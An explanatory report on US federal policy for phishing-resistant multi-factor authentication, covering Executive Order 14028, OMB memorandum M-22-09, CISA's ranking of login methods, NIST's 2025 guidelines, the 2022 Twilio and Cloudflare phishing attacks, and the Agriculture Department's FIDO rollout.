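The evidence on security keys is much thinner than their perfect scores suggest. A margin of 28 points around a score of 100% corresponds to only about ten cases. The sample also included just two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys, and the keys stopped both. In Google's public summary, *New research*, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) wrote that "zero users that exclusively use security keys fell victim to targeted phishing". This is accurate, but two attacks are too few to show whether security keys always work or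 only usually do. The way security keys work is a stronger reason to expect them to stop relays.

The study has other limits as evidence about federal staff. It covered ordinary Google accounts, and only attackers Google already knew how to identify. Google didn't assign the methods at random, so people who chose security keys may have been more careful in other ways. Thomas and Moscicki say the targeted attackers included "hack for hire" groups that charged around $750 per account. A foreign intelligence service after a government official's mailbox could spend far more, so text codes might stop fewer than 76% of its attacks.

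Doerfler and colleagues also measured how often the methods locked out account owners. People who had turned on two-factor login passed 67% of requests for a security key and 82% of requests for a text code. Almost everyone who tried to use a security key succeeded, so the failures came mainly from people who skipped the request or gave up, probably because many didn't have the key with them. An organisation that requires security keys has to give those people another way to log in that attackers can't phish.

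## The 2021 executive order and memorandum M-22-09

By early 2021 agencies could use PIV cards or FIDO2 devices to defeat relay attacks, but they had no firm deadline to stop accepting logins that were vulnerable to them. The White House set one in two steps. In May 2021 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to adopt MFA within 180 days, without specifying which kind. In January 2022 OMB issued M-22-09, which required agencies to stop relying on codes and push approvals for their own staff.

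### SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the executive order

The breach at SolarWinds, a company that sells network management software, did the most to shape Biden's order. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, tampered with SolarWinds' build process, so customers installed the SVR's code along with the company's own. Federal agencies were among the victims.

Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. That evening a senior official told reporters that the response to SolarWinds had revealed the "hard truth" that agencies had not consistently put some of the most basic defences in place. The administration therefore picked five measures to roll out quickly, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021). They were MFA, encryption, activity logs, software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion,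 and zero trust, a security approach that checks every user and device and trusts no network by default.

The order came days after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company, with ransomware, which typically locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Many people associated the order with this attack. S&P Global (2021) reported the official's view that the SolarWinds and Colonial attacks had common causes, including a "laissez-faire attitude" to security. But the official also said that work on the order had begun in about the second week of the administration, more than three months before the Colonial attack. That attack can't have been the original reason for the work, though it probably made the order more urgent and drew more attention to it.

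The SVR's code arrived inside software the agencies had chosen to install, so MFA would not have kept it out. MFA can limit what an intruder does next, for example by making a stolen password less useful on other systems. The official made a similar claim about the five measures together, which were meant to make it harder for an attacker to break into a network and operate there.

### The 180-day deadline

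The order's MFA clause is short. Agencies had 180 days, until 8 November 2021, to adopt MFA and to encrypt their data, "to the maximum extent" consistent with records laws and other applicable laws. The official text, the Federal Register's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), adds two duties for the heads of civilian agencies:

- They had to report their progress to CISA, OMB and the president's national security adviser every 60 days until MFA and encryption covered the whole agency.
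- If they missed the deadline, they had to give the same officials a written rationale.

At the press call, the official described a stricter rule for encryption, under which the National Security Council would have to approve any waiver. The clause contains no such waiver for either measure. An agency that missed the deadline had to explain why, but nobody had to approve the explanation.

The order also did not define MFA, although it defined eleven other terms, including zero trust. An agency could therefore have met the deadline with text-message codes, which a look-alike site can relay to the real one.

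The order also required every agency to write a plan for zero trust within 60 days. This requirement had more influence on later policy, because OMB issued its phishing-resistance rule as an addition to those plans.

Biden could not use the order to set login rules for companies in general. The White House fact sheet *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) acknowledges that private companies that run critical infrastructure decide for themselves how much to spend on security, and encourages them to follow the government's lead. For companies that sell software to the government, the order relied on the threat of not buying their products. It told NIST to publish guidance on secure software development, including MFA "across the enterprise" on the supplier's own systems, and on how suppliers should attest that they comply.

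A reporter asked about companies that are not contractors. The official replied that the administration had worked within the limits of an executive order, and that Congress could now consider which measures to apply more widely and whether the government needed more authority.

### From any MFA to phishing-resistant MFA

OMB published a draft of its zero trust strategy in September 2021 and took public comments until 21 September, about seven weeks before the order's MFA deadline. The draft proposed ruling out several common kinds of MFA, so an agency that adopted text-message codes to meet the November deadline would soon have to replace them.

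The draft gave two main reasons. The first was that ordinary MFA often fails to stop relay attacks. The second was that government staff are among the most valuable targets for phishing and, unlike the general public, have an employer who can give them a PIV card or security key and train them to use it.

Shalanda Young, OMB's acting director, issued the final version, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), on 26 January 2022. It kept the core rule but changed much of the detail around it.

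| | Draft, September 2021 | Final, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of phishing-resistant | NIST's definition of "verifier-impersonation resistant" | OMB's own wording |
| PIV or FIDO2 | Either, with speed as the highest priority | PIV as the primary method, FIDO2 where PIV is impractical |
| Weaker logins in emergencies | Only with the chief information officer's approval, monitoring and periodic review | Agencies keep exceptional procedures, with no approval rule |
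| Privileged-access tools | May not replace MFA | Not a general replacement, but useful for systems that are hard to modernise |
| Passwords | No forced special characters or regular changes; check against lists of stolen passwords | No forced special characters or regular changes, with a one-year deadline; no checking rule |
| Phishing-resistant option for the public | No date | Within one year |
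| Agency plans | Sent to OMB | Sent to OMB and CISA, and OMB must concur |
| Funding | Reprioritise money in fiscal 2022 | Find money internally in fiscal 2022 and 2023 |

The final version is stricter about dates and gives OMB more control over agency plans, but it is looser about exceptions. Exceptions matter because attackers look for the weakest login a system still accepts. The draft would have required a named senior official to approve each use of a phishable login and reconsider it periodically. Without that rule, a temporary exception can more easily become permanent.

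### What counts as phishing-resistant

M-22-09 defines phishing-resistant authentication as a login process designed to detect and stop any disclosure of "authentication secrets and outputs" to a fake site or application. Secrets include passwords and private keys, and outputs are whatever the login produces, such as a six-digit code.

Read literally, the definition fits FIDO2 better than PIV, because a PIV card does give the look-alike site a signature, though the attacker can't use it on the real one. This is unlikely to cause confusion, because Young names both PIV and WebAuthn as qualifying methods. But an agency judging a newer method should ask whether an attacker could use what the fake site receives, not only whether the site receives anything.

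### Logging in to applications, not networks

M-22-09 requires agencies to enforce MFA "at the application layer, instead of the network layer". An agency therefore cannot ask for a PIV card at the network and only a password at each application. A payroll system, for example, must require MFA either directly or through a central login service.

The reason is zero trust, under which agencies must treat a request from inside their own network as no less risky than one from the public internet. Over time, they are to stop using network logins altogether.

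To get agencies started, OMB told each one to choose at least one internal system of moderate sensitivity that was not reachable from the internet. Agencies had a year to make that system fully and securely usable online without a virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff commonly use to reach an office network from outside.

Three other requirements support the rule:

- Agencies must run centralised identity systems that can connect to their applications. Besides making strong logins easier to add, this lets an agency promptly shut off a departing employee's access.
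- These systems should also handle logins through scripts and command-line tools, which technical staff use to control computers by typing instructions. A rule that covered only web pages would leave out many of the people with the most powerful accounts.
- When deciding whether to let someone in, agencies must consider at least one fact about her device as well as her identity, such as whether the agency recognises the laptop or whether its software is up to date.

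### Staff, contractors and partners

The phishing-resistant requirement covers agency staff, contractors and "partners". According to OMB, partners are users outside the agency whose use of its systems calls for a strong form of MFA, such as contractors submitting financial information. The draft also gave the example of non-federal organisations that register .gov addresses, but the final version omits this example.

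Each agency decides who its partners are, based on its own systems and missions. This is sensible, since OMB can't list every outside user of every federal system, but two agencies could treat similar users differently. An agency that finds the rule burdensome also has a reason to define its partners narrowly.

The partner category can reach employees of private companies because the mandate applies to federal systems rather than to particular people or companies. A contractor's accountant may need a security key to submit figures to an agency, while her employer can still protect its own accounts with a password.

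### Ending the phishable methods

Earlier federal rules had mostly told agencies to issue PIV cards and make systems accept them. OMB's new rule deals with the weaker methods that those systems still accepted. For routine self-service access by staff, contractors and partners, agency systems must stop accepting any login method that phishing can defeat. OMB lists some of them:

- codes or calls to a registered phone number
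- one-time codes, including those from an app
- push notifications.

The list is not complete. A password alone does not qualify either, because it fails the same test. Number matching, which CISA recommends as an interim measure, is a push method, so it also does not satisfy the rule for staff.

Removing these methods closes the gap that the PIV programme left open, because a look-alike site then has no weaker login to relay.

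The words "routine" and "self-service" limit the rule, though. "Self-service" appears to leave room for cases where a help desk or administrator steps in. These qualifiers let an agency help an employee who has lost her card, but they also let it keep a weaker login method for exceptional cases.

### PIV first, with FIDO2 allowed

M-22-09 kept PIV as the primary way to log in to federal systems, a role M-19-17 gave it in 2019. OMB expected PIV, including derived PIV credentials on phones and other devices, to be the simplest way to comply on many systems, since staff generally had cards already.

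But OMB also accepted that PIV would not be practical everywhere. Agencies may use other phishing-resistant methods, such as FIDO2 and WebAuthn, where it is not. These methods can cover seasonal workers without cards and phones without card slots, two cases agencies had cited as reasons for keeping passwords.

Young asked agencies to manage these alternatives centrally "to the greatest extent possible". Central management ties each key to an employee whose identity the agency has checked and lets the agency remove a lost key in one place.

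The draft's highest priority was to get a phishing-resistant requirement in place quickly, whether by PIV or an alternative. The final version's preference for PIV keeps the link to in-person identity checks, but it may slow down an agency that could deploy security keys sooner than it could make an old application read certificates.

### Recovery, privileged access and passwords

An employee who loses her card needs a way to regain access, and that process bypasses the normal login. OMB therefore expects recovery to be rare and to use "high-friction methods", meaning steps that take an attacker effort, such as verification in person or over live video. Using a code sent to her phone would make the account vulnerable to phishing again.

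Young words these expectations more weakly than the main rule. Agencies "must" require phishing-resistant logins, but recovery "should" be difficult to abuse. Young doesn't specify how an agency must check someone's identity over video, who may approve a recovery or how often an agency must review its procedures.

Privileged-access management tools, which control the accounts administrators use to run important systems, present a related problem. An administrator might log in to the tool with a PIV card and receive a temporary password for an old server that can't read the card. The password's short life limits the damage if someone steals it, but the server still checks only one factor.

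The draft barred agencies from using such tools in place of MFA when people log in to a system. The final version says that agencies should not use them as a general substitute for MFA, or for routine access to old systems that need modernising, but calls them important for protecting powerful systems that are difficult to modernise in the near term. This compromise is reasonable for an ageing server, whose administrator might otherwise be left with a permanent password. But each agency judges which of its own systems are "difficult" to modernise, and agencies had long cited old applications as a reason for delay.

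OMB also changed the rules for passwords, since many systems would go on using them as one factor. Agencies had to stop requiring special characters and regular password changes within a year, because OMB said these requirements tend to make people choose weaker passwords or reuse them. It told agencies not to wait for other protections before dropping them. It also encouraged agencies to move towards MFA that doesn't involve a password, such as a PIN-protected security key.

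The draft would have required agencies to check staff passwords against lists of known weak and stolen ones, through services that CISA would provide or identify. The final version drops this requirement.

### The rule for the public

Public-facing agency systems that support MFA must offer a phishing-resistant option, but members of the public may keep using a weaker one. For example, someone checking her benefits online could log in with a security key or stay with text-message codes.

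OMB's reason was that a strict rule could lock some people out of services they depend on. Some have no up-to-date device, and according to the draft, some have only a landline. Agencies can require staff to carry a card because they issue the card, but they have no similar way to equip everyone who uses a public website.

Most people have no PIV card, so in practice the phishing-resistant option has to be based on WebAuthn. OMB also told agencies not to ask members of the public for the make or model of their device, as they might ask staff, because it preferred to collect less data and let people choose their own devices.

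The duty applies only to public systems "that support MFA", so an agency whose public site offers only password login does not have to add a phishing-resistant option under this clause. The option also protects only people who turn off their weaker login methods.

Some public systems affect the government directly. OMB's examples are systems that handle background investigations before hiring, or contractors' financial information. An agency could treat some users of these systems as partners and require them to use the stronger login.

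### Deadlines

OMB's *Task Matrix*, an appendix to the memorandum, lists what agencies had to do and when. The table below gives the dates related to logins. The requirement to name a lead official appears only in the memorandum's main text.

| Time allowed | Date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 February 2022 | Name a lead official for the zero trust strategy |
| 60 days | 27 March 2022 | Send OMB and CISA an implementation plan for fiscal 2022 to 2024, with a budget estimate |
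| One year | 26 January 2023 | Offer the public a phishing-resistant option on systems that support MFA |
| One year | 26 January 2023 | Stop requiring special characters and regular password changes |
| One year | 26 January 2023 | Make at least one internal system securely usable over the internet |
| End of fiscal 2024 | 30 September 2024 | Meet the strategy's goals, including phishing-resistant MFA for staff |

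The most important requirement, phishing-resistant logins for staff, has no date of its own in the matrix. Its entry reads "Include in agency implementation plan". The overall deadline of 30 September 2024 still applied, but each agency proposed its own schedule for meeting it. An agency could leave its hardest applications until the final months without missing any interim date in the memorandum.

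OMB was also inconsistent about the budget estimate. It asked for one covering fiscal 2024 in the main text, but fiscal 2023 and 2024 in the matrix.

### How OMB could enforce the mandate

OMB had the most control at the beginning, when agencies needed its concurrence on their plans and it could send back any that were vague or left out the difficult systems. Each agency also named a lead whom OMB could contact. CISA received the plans too and was to work with OMB on collecting lessons and publishing further guidance.

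Later oversight was weaker because M-22-09 does not require regular reports on phishing-resistant logins. The reports that the executive order required every 60 days covered MFA in general, and an agency could stop sending them once it had fully adopted MFA and encryption, even if much of that MFA was phishable. OMB could still ask about logins in the yearly security reports that FISMA requires, but the memorandum did not require this.

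Funding was another difficulty. OMB told agencies to pay for priority goals from their own budgets in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or to seek money from sources such as the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for technology projects. Agencies had to estimate their costs for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023. Any new money Congress provided in that year's budget would arrive at most twelve months before the deadline.

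In 2011, agencies complained that M-11-11 was an unfunded mandate. M-22-09 offered a little more help with funding, but agencies still had to pay for most of the early work with money taken from other uses. Replacing one application's login may be cheap, but agencies with hundreds of old applications had to fit the work around their other priorities.

The memorandum also sets no penalty, such as a fine or automatic budget cut, for agencies that missed the deadline. Outsiders couldn't use Biden's executive order to force a late agency to act, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money from Congress. M-22-09 has no formal waiver process, so although OMB could put pressure on a late agency, the agency had no prescribed way to document why it was late or to commit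 to a new date.

The mandate still has some force because OMB can influence agencies by preparing the president's budget and overseeing their management. The 2015 Cybersecurity Sprint had also shown how quickly agencies could move under White House pressure. But officials have to keep applying that pressure, and M-22-09 gave agencies more than two and a half years to comply.

The drafters made compliance fairly easy to check. Eric Mill, an adviser to the federal chief information officer who helped write the strategy, described combining "specific and very tangible" technical steps with broader design changes, according to *Federal Zero Trust Policy Implementation* from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and government technology. The login rule is one of the tangible steps. An auditor can try to log in to an application with a text-message code and see whether it works,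 which is much simpler than judging whether an agency has adopted zero trust.

### National security systems

M-22-09 does not mention national security systems, which mostly fall outside OMB's authority. The memorandum uses a statutory definition of "agency" that includes the Defense Department, but OMB describes the strategy as a way to change civilian agencies' security.

Biden's order handled national security systems separately. It gave the Defense Secretary 60 days to work with the Director of National Intelligence and adopt requirements for these systems that were at least as strict as the order's own. The new requirements could allow exceptions for "unique mission needs", and a national security memorandum would make them official. Until that memorandum came out, the order's requirements did not apply to these systems.

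The separate track for national security systems began from the order's general MFA requirement. OMB added the phishing-resistance rule eight months after the order in M-22-09, a memorandum for the agencies it oversees, so the memorandum itself did not extend that rule to national security systems.

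## CISA's ranking of login methods, 2022, and the standards since

In August 2022, about six months after OMB issued M-22-09, Twilio, which sells messaging and phone services to other businesses, and Cloudflare, which sells web security and network services, disclosed that attackers had sent their employees text messages linking to fake login pages. Employees at both companies had entered their passwords. The attackers got into Twilio's internal systems but not Cloudflare's, and Cloudflare gave much of the credit to the security keys that every employee had to use.

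### The attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare

On 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received a text within a minute, on work and personal phones, and some of their relatives got one too, according to Cloudflare (2022). The texts linked to cloudflare-okta.com, which the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page copied the login screen of Okta, which runs Cloudflare's login service. It immediately sent each username and password to the attackers through the messaging app Telegram, then asked for a one-time code so that they could relay that too.

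Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake site, but they had no codes to give away because the company used FIDO2 security keys instead. Cloudflare's logs show that the attackers tried the correct passwords but could not log in because the real site required a key.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes a similar attack with a worse result. In mid-July the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees, posing as Twilio's IT department. Some employees entered their credentials on fake Okta pages, and the attackers used them to reach internal administrative tools. Twilio noticed the breach on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. The attack affected 209 of its more than 270,000 customers. The attackers also linked extra devices to the accounts of 93 of the roughly 75 million users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. Twilio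 later gave FIDO2 devices to all employees.

The breach also affected companies that used Twilio to deliver login codes. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio was one of two services that carried Okta's text-message codes. After Twilio reported that the attackers had accessed data relevant to Okta, Okta began routing its texts through another provider. The security of text-message codes therefore depends on the company that delivers them, however careful the user is.

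Two cases are weak evidence about security keys in general. Each company investigated itself, and Cloudflare promotes its own security products in its account of the attack. Twilio didn't specify which second factor its staff had been using, so we can't treat the cases as a direct comparison of codes with keys, though Twilio cites independent researchers who found that the wider campaign collected one-time codes through its fake pages. Cloudflare also reacted fast, confirming within two minutes of the first reports that company devices were blocking the fake site. The hosting provider took the site down about half an hour later.

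Still, the Cloudflare case provides evidence that Google's record of zero successful phishing attacks does not. Cloudflare could see the attackers use three stolen passwords and the step at which each login failed. It also found evidence on the attackers' server that they had targeted Twilio, so the two companies probably faced the same people. Employees at both companies fell for the fake pages, so alertness alone can't explain why only Cloudflare kept the attackers out.

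### The ranking

In October 2022 CISA published two fact sheets on MFA. In the main one, CISA ranked common methods from strongest to weakest by how well they resist phishing, push fatigue, SIM swapping and interception of messages between phone networks.

| Rank | Method | Weak against | CISA's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FIDO2/WebAuthn, or certificates such as those on PIV cards | None of the four threats | The "gold standard"; make moving to it a high priority |
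| 2 | Codes from an app or a small code-generating device; push with number matching | Phishing | Best option for small and medium-sized businesses that can't yet move to rank 1 |
| 3 | Push without number matching | Push fatigue and user error | Add number matching |
| 4 | Codes by text message or voice call | Phishing, interception and SIM swapping | Last resort, or a stopgap during a move to something stronger |

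CISA doesn't list phishing as a weakness of push without number matching, but it should, because an attacker who relays a phished password triggers a genuine prompt. This method therefore shares the main weakness of the methods in rank 2 and is also vulnerable to push fatigue, which supports its lower rank.

The fact sheet gives no failure rates, so the ranking rests on how each method works. Google's 2019 study of login challenges partly supports it. Prompts stopped more targeted attacks than text codes, which matches the order of ranks 3 and 4. But prompts also did slightly better against bulk phishing than app codes, which CISA ranks above them, although the margins of error overlap. The study did not measure push fatigue, which attackers used against the network equipment maker Cisco in May 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Urges Organizations to Implement Phishing-Resistant MFA*.

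The order of the lower three ranks hardly matters for federal staff, because M-22-09 rules out all three for routine logins. It matters more to a company choosing what to use until it can afford a better method.

CISA and OMB also emphasise different methods within the top rank. OMB made PIV the primary method because agencies already issued the cards. CISA, writing for all organisations, calls FIDO2/WebAuthn the only widely available phishing-resistant method. In its view, certificates suit large, complex organisations but require "highly mature identity management practices", and fewer common services support them.

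### Number matching

The second fact sheet, CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), deals with push fatigue. CISA warns that a thief who has an employee's password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time. The employee may approve one by accident, to stop the prompts, or because she assumes that one of them must be genuine.

Number matching stops push fatigue attacks because the user must type a number that appears only on the thief's screen. Sending more prompts doesn't help the thief, because each login attempt has a new number. In the 2025 NIST guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues similarly recommend making the user transfer a secret between devices rather than just approve a request.

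CISA calls number matching an interim measure because it is weaker than phishing-resistant MFA. An attacker could give a user the number through a look-alike site or by calling and pretending to be from the help desk. The number ties the user's approval to a particular login attempt, but the user still has to judge whether that attempt is their own.

Number matching also requires some work after setup. CISA advises organisations to investigate every denied prompt and to train staff to report prompts they didn't expect. The login service sends a prompt only after it has accepted the password, so a denied prompt may be the first sign that someone has stolen the password.

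### What to protect first

CISA expects most organisations to introduce phishing-resistant MFA in phases, and suggests setting the order partly by which systems most need protection. Attackers often target email, file servers and remote access. They also try to take over identity servers, which let them create new accounts or seize existing ones.

The other question is which people attackers would most like to impersonate. A system administrator may have access to every system in the organisation. CISA also mentions lawyers who can search colleagues' email, including deleted messages, and human resources staff who can open personnel records. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a thief could do with someone's account.

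CISA recommends starting with services that already support FIDO2, which include most hosted email and single sign-on systems. Help-desk staff and IT administrators make a good first group of users. Where a system can't support MFA at all, the organisation should plan to upgrade or replace it and tell senior leaders about the risk in the meantime. CISA also wants senior leaders to make the decision to switch, because they are best placed to deal with staff who object.

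This sequence produces benefits early, since email and single sign-on protect a lot of valuable data. The oldest applications, which had kept federal agencies reliant on passwords since the PIV programme began, come last.

The fact sheets are advice, and both include a note that OMB requires agencies to adopt phishing-resistant MFA. A private company breaks no federal rule by ignoring the fact sheets, unless a contract or another law sets a similar requirement.

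### NIST's assurance levels

In July 2025 NIST published the fourth edition of its login guidelines, SP 800-63-4, which replaced the 2017 edition. NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, according to how confident a site can be that the person logging in controls the device or password registered to the account. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets these requirements:

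| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Basic | High | Very high |
| Factors | One is enough | Two | Two, one of them a private key that can't leave its hardware |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Sites must offer it; federal agencies must require it of staff, contractors and partners | Required for everyone |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed, with conditions | Barred |
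| Longest session before a new login | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Logout after inactivity | Optional | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

Level 2 does not by itself require phishing-resistant login. A member of the public can reach it with a password and a six-digit code, which CISA places in rank 2, as long as the site also offers a phishing-resistant option. For federal staff, NIST adds a requirement to use phishing-resistant login, and it names the same groups as M-22-09. That requirement would remain in NIST's guidelines even if OMB withdrew its memorandum.

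The guidelines go further than M-22-09, which did not cover public sites that don't support MFA. NIST requires agencies to use at least level 2 whenever they make personal information available online. A benefits site that shows people their own records must therefore support MFA and offer a phishing-resistant option.

NIST also separates two methods that CISA ranks together. Temoshok and colleagues consider PIV's protection, which binds the login to the connection, more secure than FIDO2's, which binds it to the site's name. The difference matters if an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate for the real payroll.agency.example and diverts an employee's traffic to his own server. The site name is correct and her browser accepts the certificate, so her FIDO2 device signs the challenge, and the attacker can relay the signature to the real site. A PIV card signs the record of her connection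 to the attacker, which doesn't match the record of his connection to the real site, so the relay fails.

This attack is far harder than buying a lookalike domain because it requires a certificate for someone else's website and control over the victim's traffic. NIST accepts both methods as phishing-resistant, even at assurance level 3.

### Synced passkeys

NIST first gave detailed rules for synced passkeys in a 2024 supplement by Galluzzo, Regenscheid and colleagues, *Incorporating Syncable Authenticators Into NIST SP 800-63B*. The 2025 edition of SP 800-63B replaced it. Under NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, a properly configured synced passkey counts as phishing-resistant. It can't reach level 3, because its private key can leave the hardware when it is copied to the cloud.

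Every synced key must be encrypted in the cloud, and the account that holds it must have MFA at level 2 or the equivalent. Agencies that let staff use synced passkeys have further duties, which Temoshok and colleagues list:

- The cloud service must meet the security requirements that FISMA sets for systems of moderate sensitivity, or equivalent ones.
- The agency must manage the phones and laptops that hold the keys, and stop them from syncing to unauthorised devices or services.
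- The agency must control the accounts that give access to the synced keys.

These conditions address the case of an employee who copies a work passkey to a home computer. A website can enforce them by checking two further flags in the signed data that a FIDO2 device returns, which show whether the passkey can be synced and whether it has been. A site that wants only device-bound keys can refuse any passkey that can be synced.

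NIST is more lenient with the public. It says agencies shouldn't refuse the public's passkeys just because the device can't prove its make and model through attestation, since refusing them would probably push people towards text-message codes. The reasoning is sound, because a synced passkey, unlike a text code, protects against look-alike sites.

The account that stores the passkeys is still a weak point. Level 2 allows phishable codes, so a thief may be able to get into the account by phishing and then try to recover the passkeys. To counter this, NIST recommends, but does not require, encrypting the passkeys with a secret that only the user knows.

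### Ways around a phishing-resistant login

CISA's "gold standard" label ranks login methods against each other, and the evidence from Google and Cloudflare is consistent with that ranking. But an attacker who can't relay a login can look for another way into the account. CISA's fact sheets cover fallback methods but contain little about help-desk resets or stolen sessions, for which NIST is the main source of advice.

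An account is only as secure as the weakest login method it accepts, so a security key with a text-code backup gives only rank 4 protection on CISA's scale. CISA recommends extra controls, such as number matching, for systems that can't yet use phishing-resistant MFA, and describes text codes as temporary. Its fact sheet doesn't include a step for turning off the old methods once the new ones work. M-22-09 does require this for staff, so it is more protective than CISA's advice on this point. Cloudflare had already done the equivalent by requiring a key for every application, including old ones that it put behind its own access software.

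Help-desk resets are harder to deal with because people do lose their keys. CISA suggests giving help-desk staff phishing-resistant logins early, which protects their own accounts but doesn't stop a caller from persuading them to reset someone else's. Temoshok and colleagues say the cost of running call centres encourages organisations to use cheap and often less secure backup methods.

NIST's reply is to set minimum requirements for recovery. Someone who has lost access to a level 2 account must do one of the following:

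- provide two recovery codes obtained in different ways, such as one she printed out in advance and one sent to her phone
- provide one recovery code and use another login method already registered to the account
- repeat the identity checks from when she opened the account, if there were any.

The site must also notify her at the addresses it has on file, so that she can report the request if someone else made it.

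These rules would stop a thief who has only a persuasive story, if the help desk follows them. They don't fully stop phishing, because a fake recovery page could collect two typed codes as easily as one. The notification may reach the employee only after the thief has access to the account. NIST also lets organisations add their own methods, including a conversation with a support agent, if they analyse the risk and document the choice.

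Account recovery is stricter at level 3 than at level 2 only if the organisation originally checked the user's identity in person to NIST's highest standard. In that case, it must compare her with the fingerprint or other biometric it collected then. Otherwise, Temoshok and colleagues apply the level 2 recovery rules. An account can therefore require the strongest login and still accept two typed codes from someone who claims to have lost the key. The PIV rules on fingerprint matching are stricter, while M-22-09 leaves the details of recovery to agencies.

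An attacker who steals a session bypasses the login altogether. The employee's browser usually keeps the session secret in a small file called a cookie, which malicious software on her laptop can copy. The Cloudflare attackers had prepared a similar way past the login. After an employee entered a password and code, their fake page would have started downloading a program for controlling the computer remotely. Cloudflare found that no employee got that far and says its security software would have blocked the program.

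NIST's main defence is to limit how long a stolen session lasts. If a thief copies a session cookie one hour after the employee logs in, he has up to 23 hours to use it under the recommended level 2 limit, or 11 hours at level 3. The inactivity limit may not help, because the thief's own activity resets it. After its breach, Twilio similarly made applications that used its Okta login renew their access more often.

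A newer defence ties the session to the device. The browser proves that it holds a key in the laptop's protected storage, so a copied cookie is useless on another machine. Temoshok and colleagues describe the specification for this as "emerging" and don't require it. The defence wouldn't stop malicious software from using the session on the employee's own laptop.

Single sign-on complicates the time limits. The central login service and each application keep separate sessions, so an application's session can end while the central one is still open. When the employee returns, the central service may readmit her without asking for her security key, and it could do the same for a thief who has taken over her central session. NIST makes each application responsible for checking how recently the user actually logged in.

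## How agencies replaced phishable logins, 2022 to 2026

Most office staff already had smart cards, so complying with M-22-09 meant requiring them to use the cards. The harder cases were people who couldn't get or use a card and systems that couldn't read one. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) worked mainly on the first problem, and the Interior Department's 2022 directive dealt with the second.

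### Agriculture's workers without cards

USDA has more than 130,000 employees. CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, which the two agencies published in November 2024, describes three groups for whom the PIV card didn't work:

- Seasonal workers could not get the same card as permanent staff, because of OMB's guidelines and security and administrative concerns.
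- New employees who were eligible for a card could wait months for it.
- Staff in biocontainment laboratories had to decontaminate what they took out with them, and the card would not survive the process.

When staff had no card, USDA used to grant a waiver and issue a username and password. As a result, some of its newest and most temporary staff had the logins that were easiest to phish. The department decided this risk was no longer acceptable and began looking for a replacement before OMB issued M-22-09.

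Its identity team started with the list of password waivers and exemptions, which showed who would still be open to phishing if everyone else used a card. The team then looked at what employees logged in to and found that four services met most of their needs: Windows on the desktop, Microsoft's office software, the VPN and the department's single sign-on system.

USDA next piloted two kinds of device-bound FIDO login. One was Windows Hello for Business, which keeps the private key in a security chip inside the employee's computer, so there is nothing extra to carry or lose. The other was a separate security key that met the federal standard for cryptographic hardware. The security key can move between computers, which suits staff who share them.

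The department did not have to add FIDO to each application. Its single sign-on system, eAuthentication, already handled logins for more than 600 of them, and its Microsoft cloud identity service, now called Entra ID, already supported FIDO. USDA connected the two. A seasonal worker opening an internal application now logs in as follows:

1. The application sends her browser to eAuthentication.
2. She chooses "USDA Work Account", and eAuthentication sends her browser on to Entra ID.
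3. Entra ID sends a challenge, and her computer's chip or security key signs it.
4. Entra ID confirms her identity to eAuthentication through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one login service vouch for a user to another.
5. eAuthentication admits her to the application.

The application never handles the FIDO signature, so its code doesn't have to change. This let USDA avoid much of the work that had slowed the PIV programme. The design also makes the central service a more valuable target.

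FIDO2 keys don't come with PIV's identity checks, so USDA needed another way to decide who should have a credential. It used its central human resources system as the authoritative record of who worked there, including people without PIV cards. That system automatically triggers the issuing of credentials and accounts, and their removal when someone leaves.

By the time of the case study, about 40,000 users had registered. Only some of them had previously needed exemptions from PIV, so the figure doesn't show how many password waivers USDA ended. CISA attributes the speed of the change to USDA having already put its identity systems, IT support and security operations under one chief information officer. USDA also tried changes first on small groups of people whose work was not critical or who had the technical experience to fix problems quickly.

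The account, published about seven weeks after OMB's deadline, describes USDA as still moving towards phishing-resistant MFA for all its users. The four services covered most needs but not all, and USDA was piloting security keys for biocontainment staff. It also planned to use more information about risk when deciding whether to admit a user.

USDA and CISA wrote this account to encourage others, and it gives no figures for cost, failed logins or attacks stopped. It is good evidence that a large department can give FIDO credentials to people without cards, but weaker evidence of how much safer the credentials made them. CISA's *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication* also claims that attackers can't compromise an account even if they trick its owner into cooperating. This is true only for relay attacks on accounts that accept no weaker login method.

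### Newer devices under the PIV standard

Agencies that wanted to use security keys or laptop chips alongside the PIV card also needed to know how these fitted into the PIV system. The earlier rules for derived PIV credentials covered cryptographic keys with certificates, typically stored on phones. The Commerce Secretary approved a new version of the PIV standard, FIPS 201-3, on 24 January 2022, two days before OMB issued M-22-09, according to NIST's *Personal Identity Verification of Federal Employees and Contractors*, a running list of updates. The new version allowed derived credentials without certificates and on other types of device.

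A FIDO2 key can become a derived PIV credential. The employee proves her identity with her PIV card, and her agency attaches the new key to her PIV account, so a thief who has only her password can't register his own key.

The new standard mainly helps people who have a PIV card but work on a device that can't read it. It does not help USDA's seasonal workers, because a derived credential depends on a valid PIV card and they have none. They can use security keys because M-22-09 permits other phishing-resistant methods where PIV is impractical.

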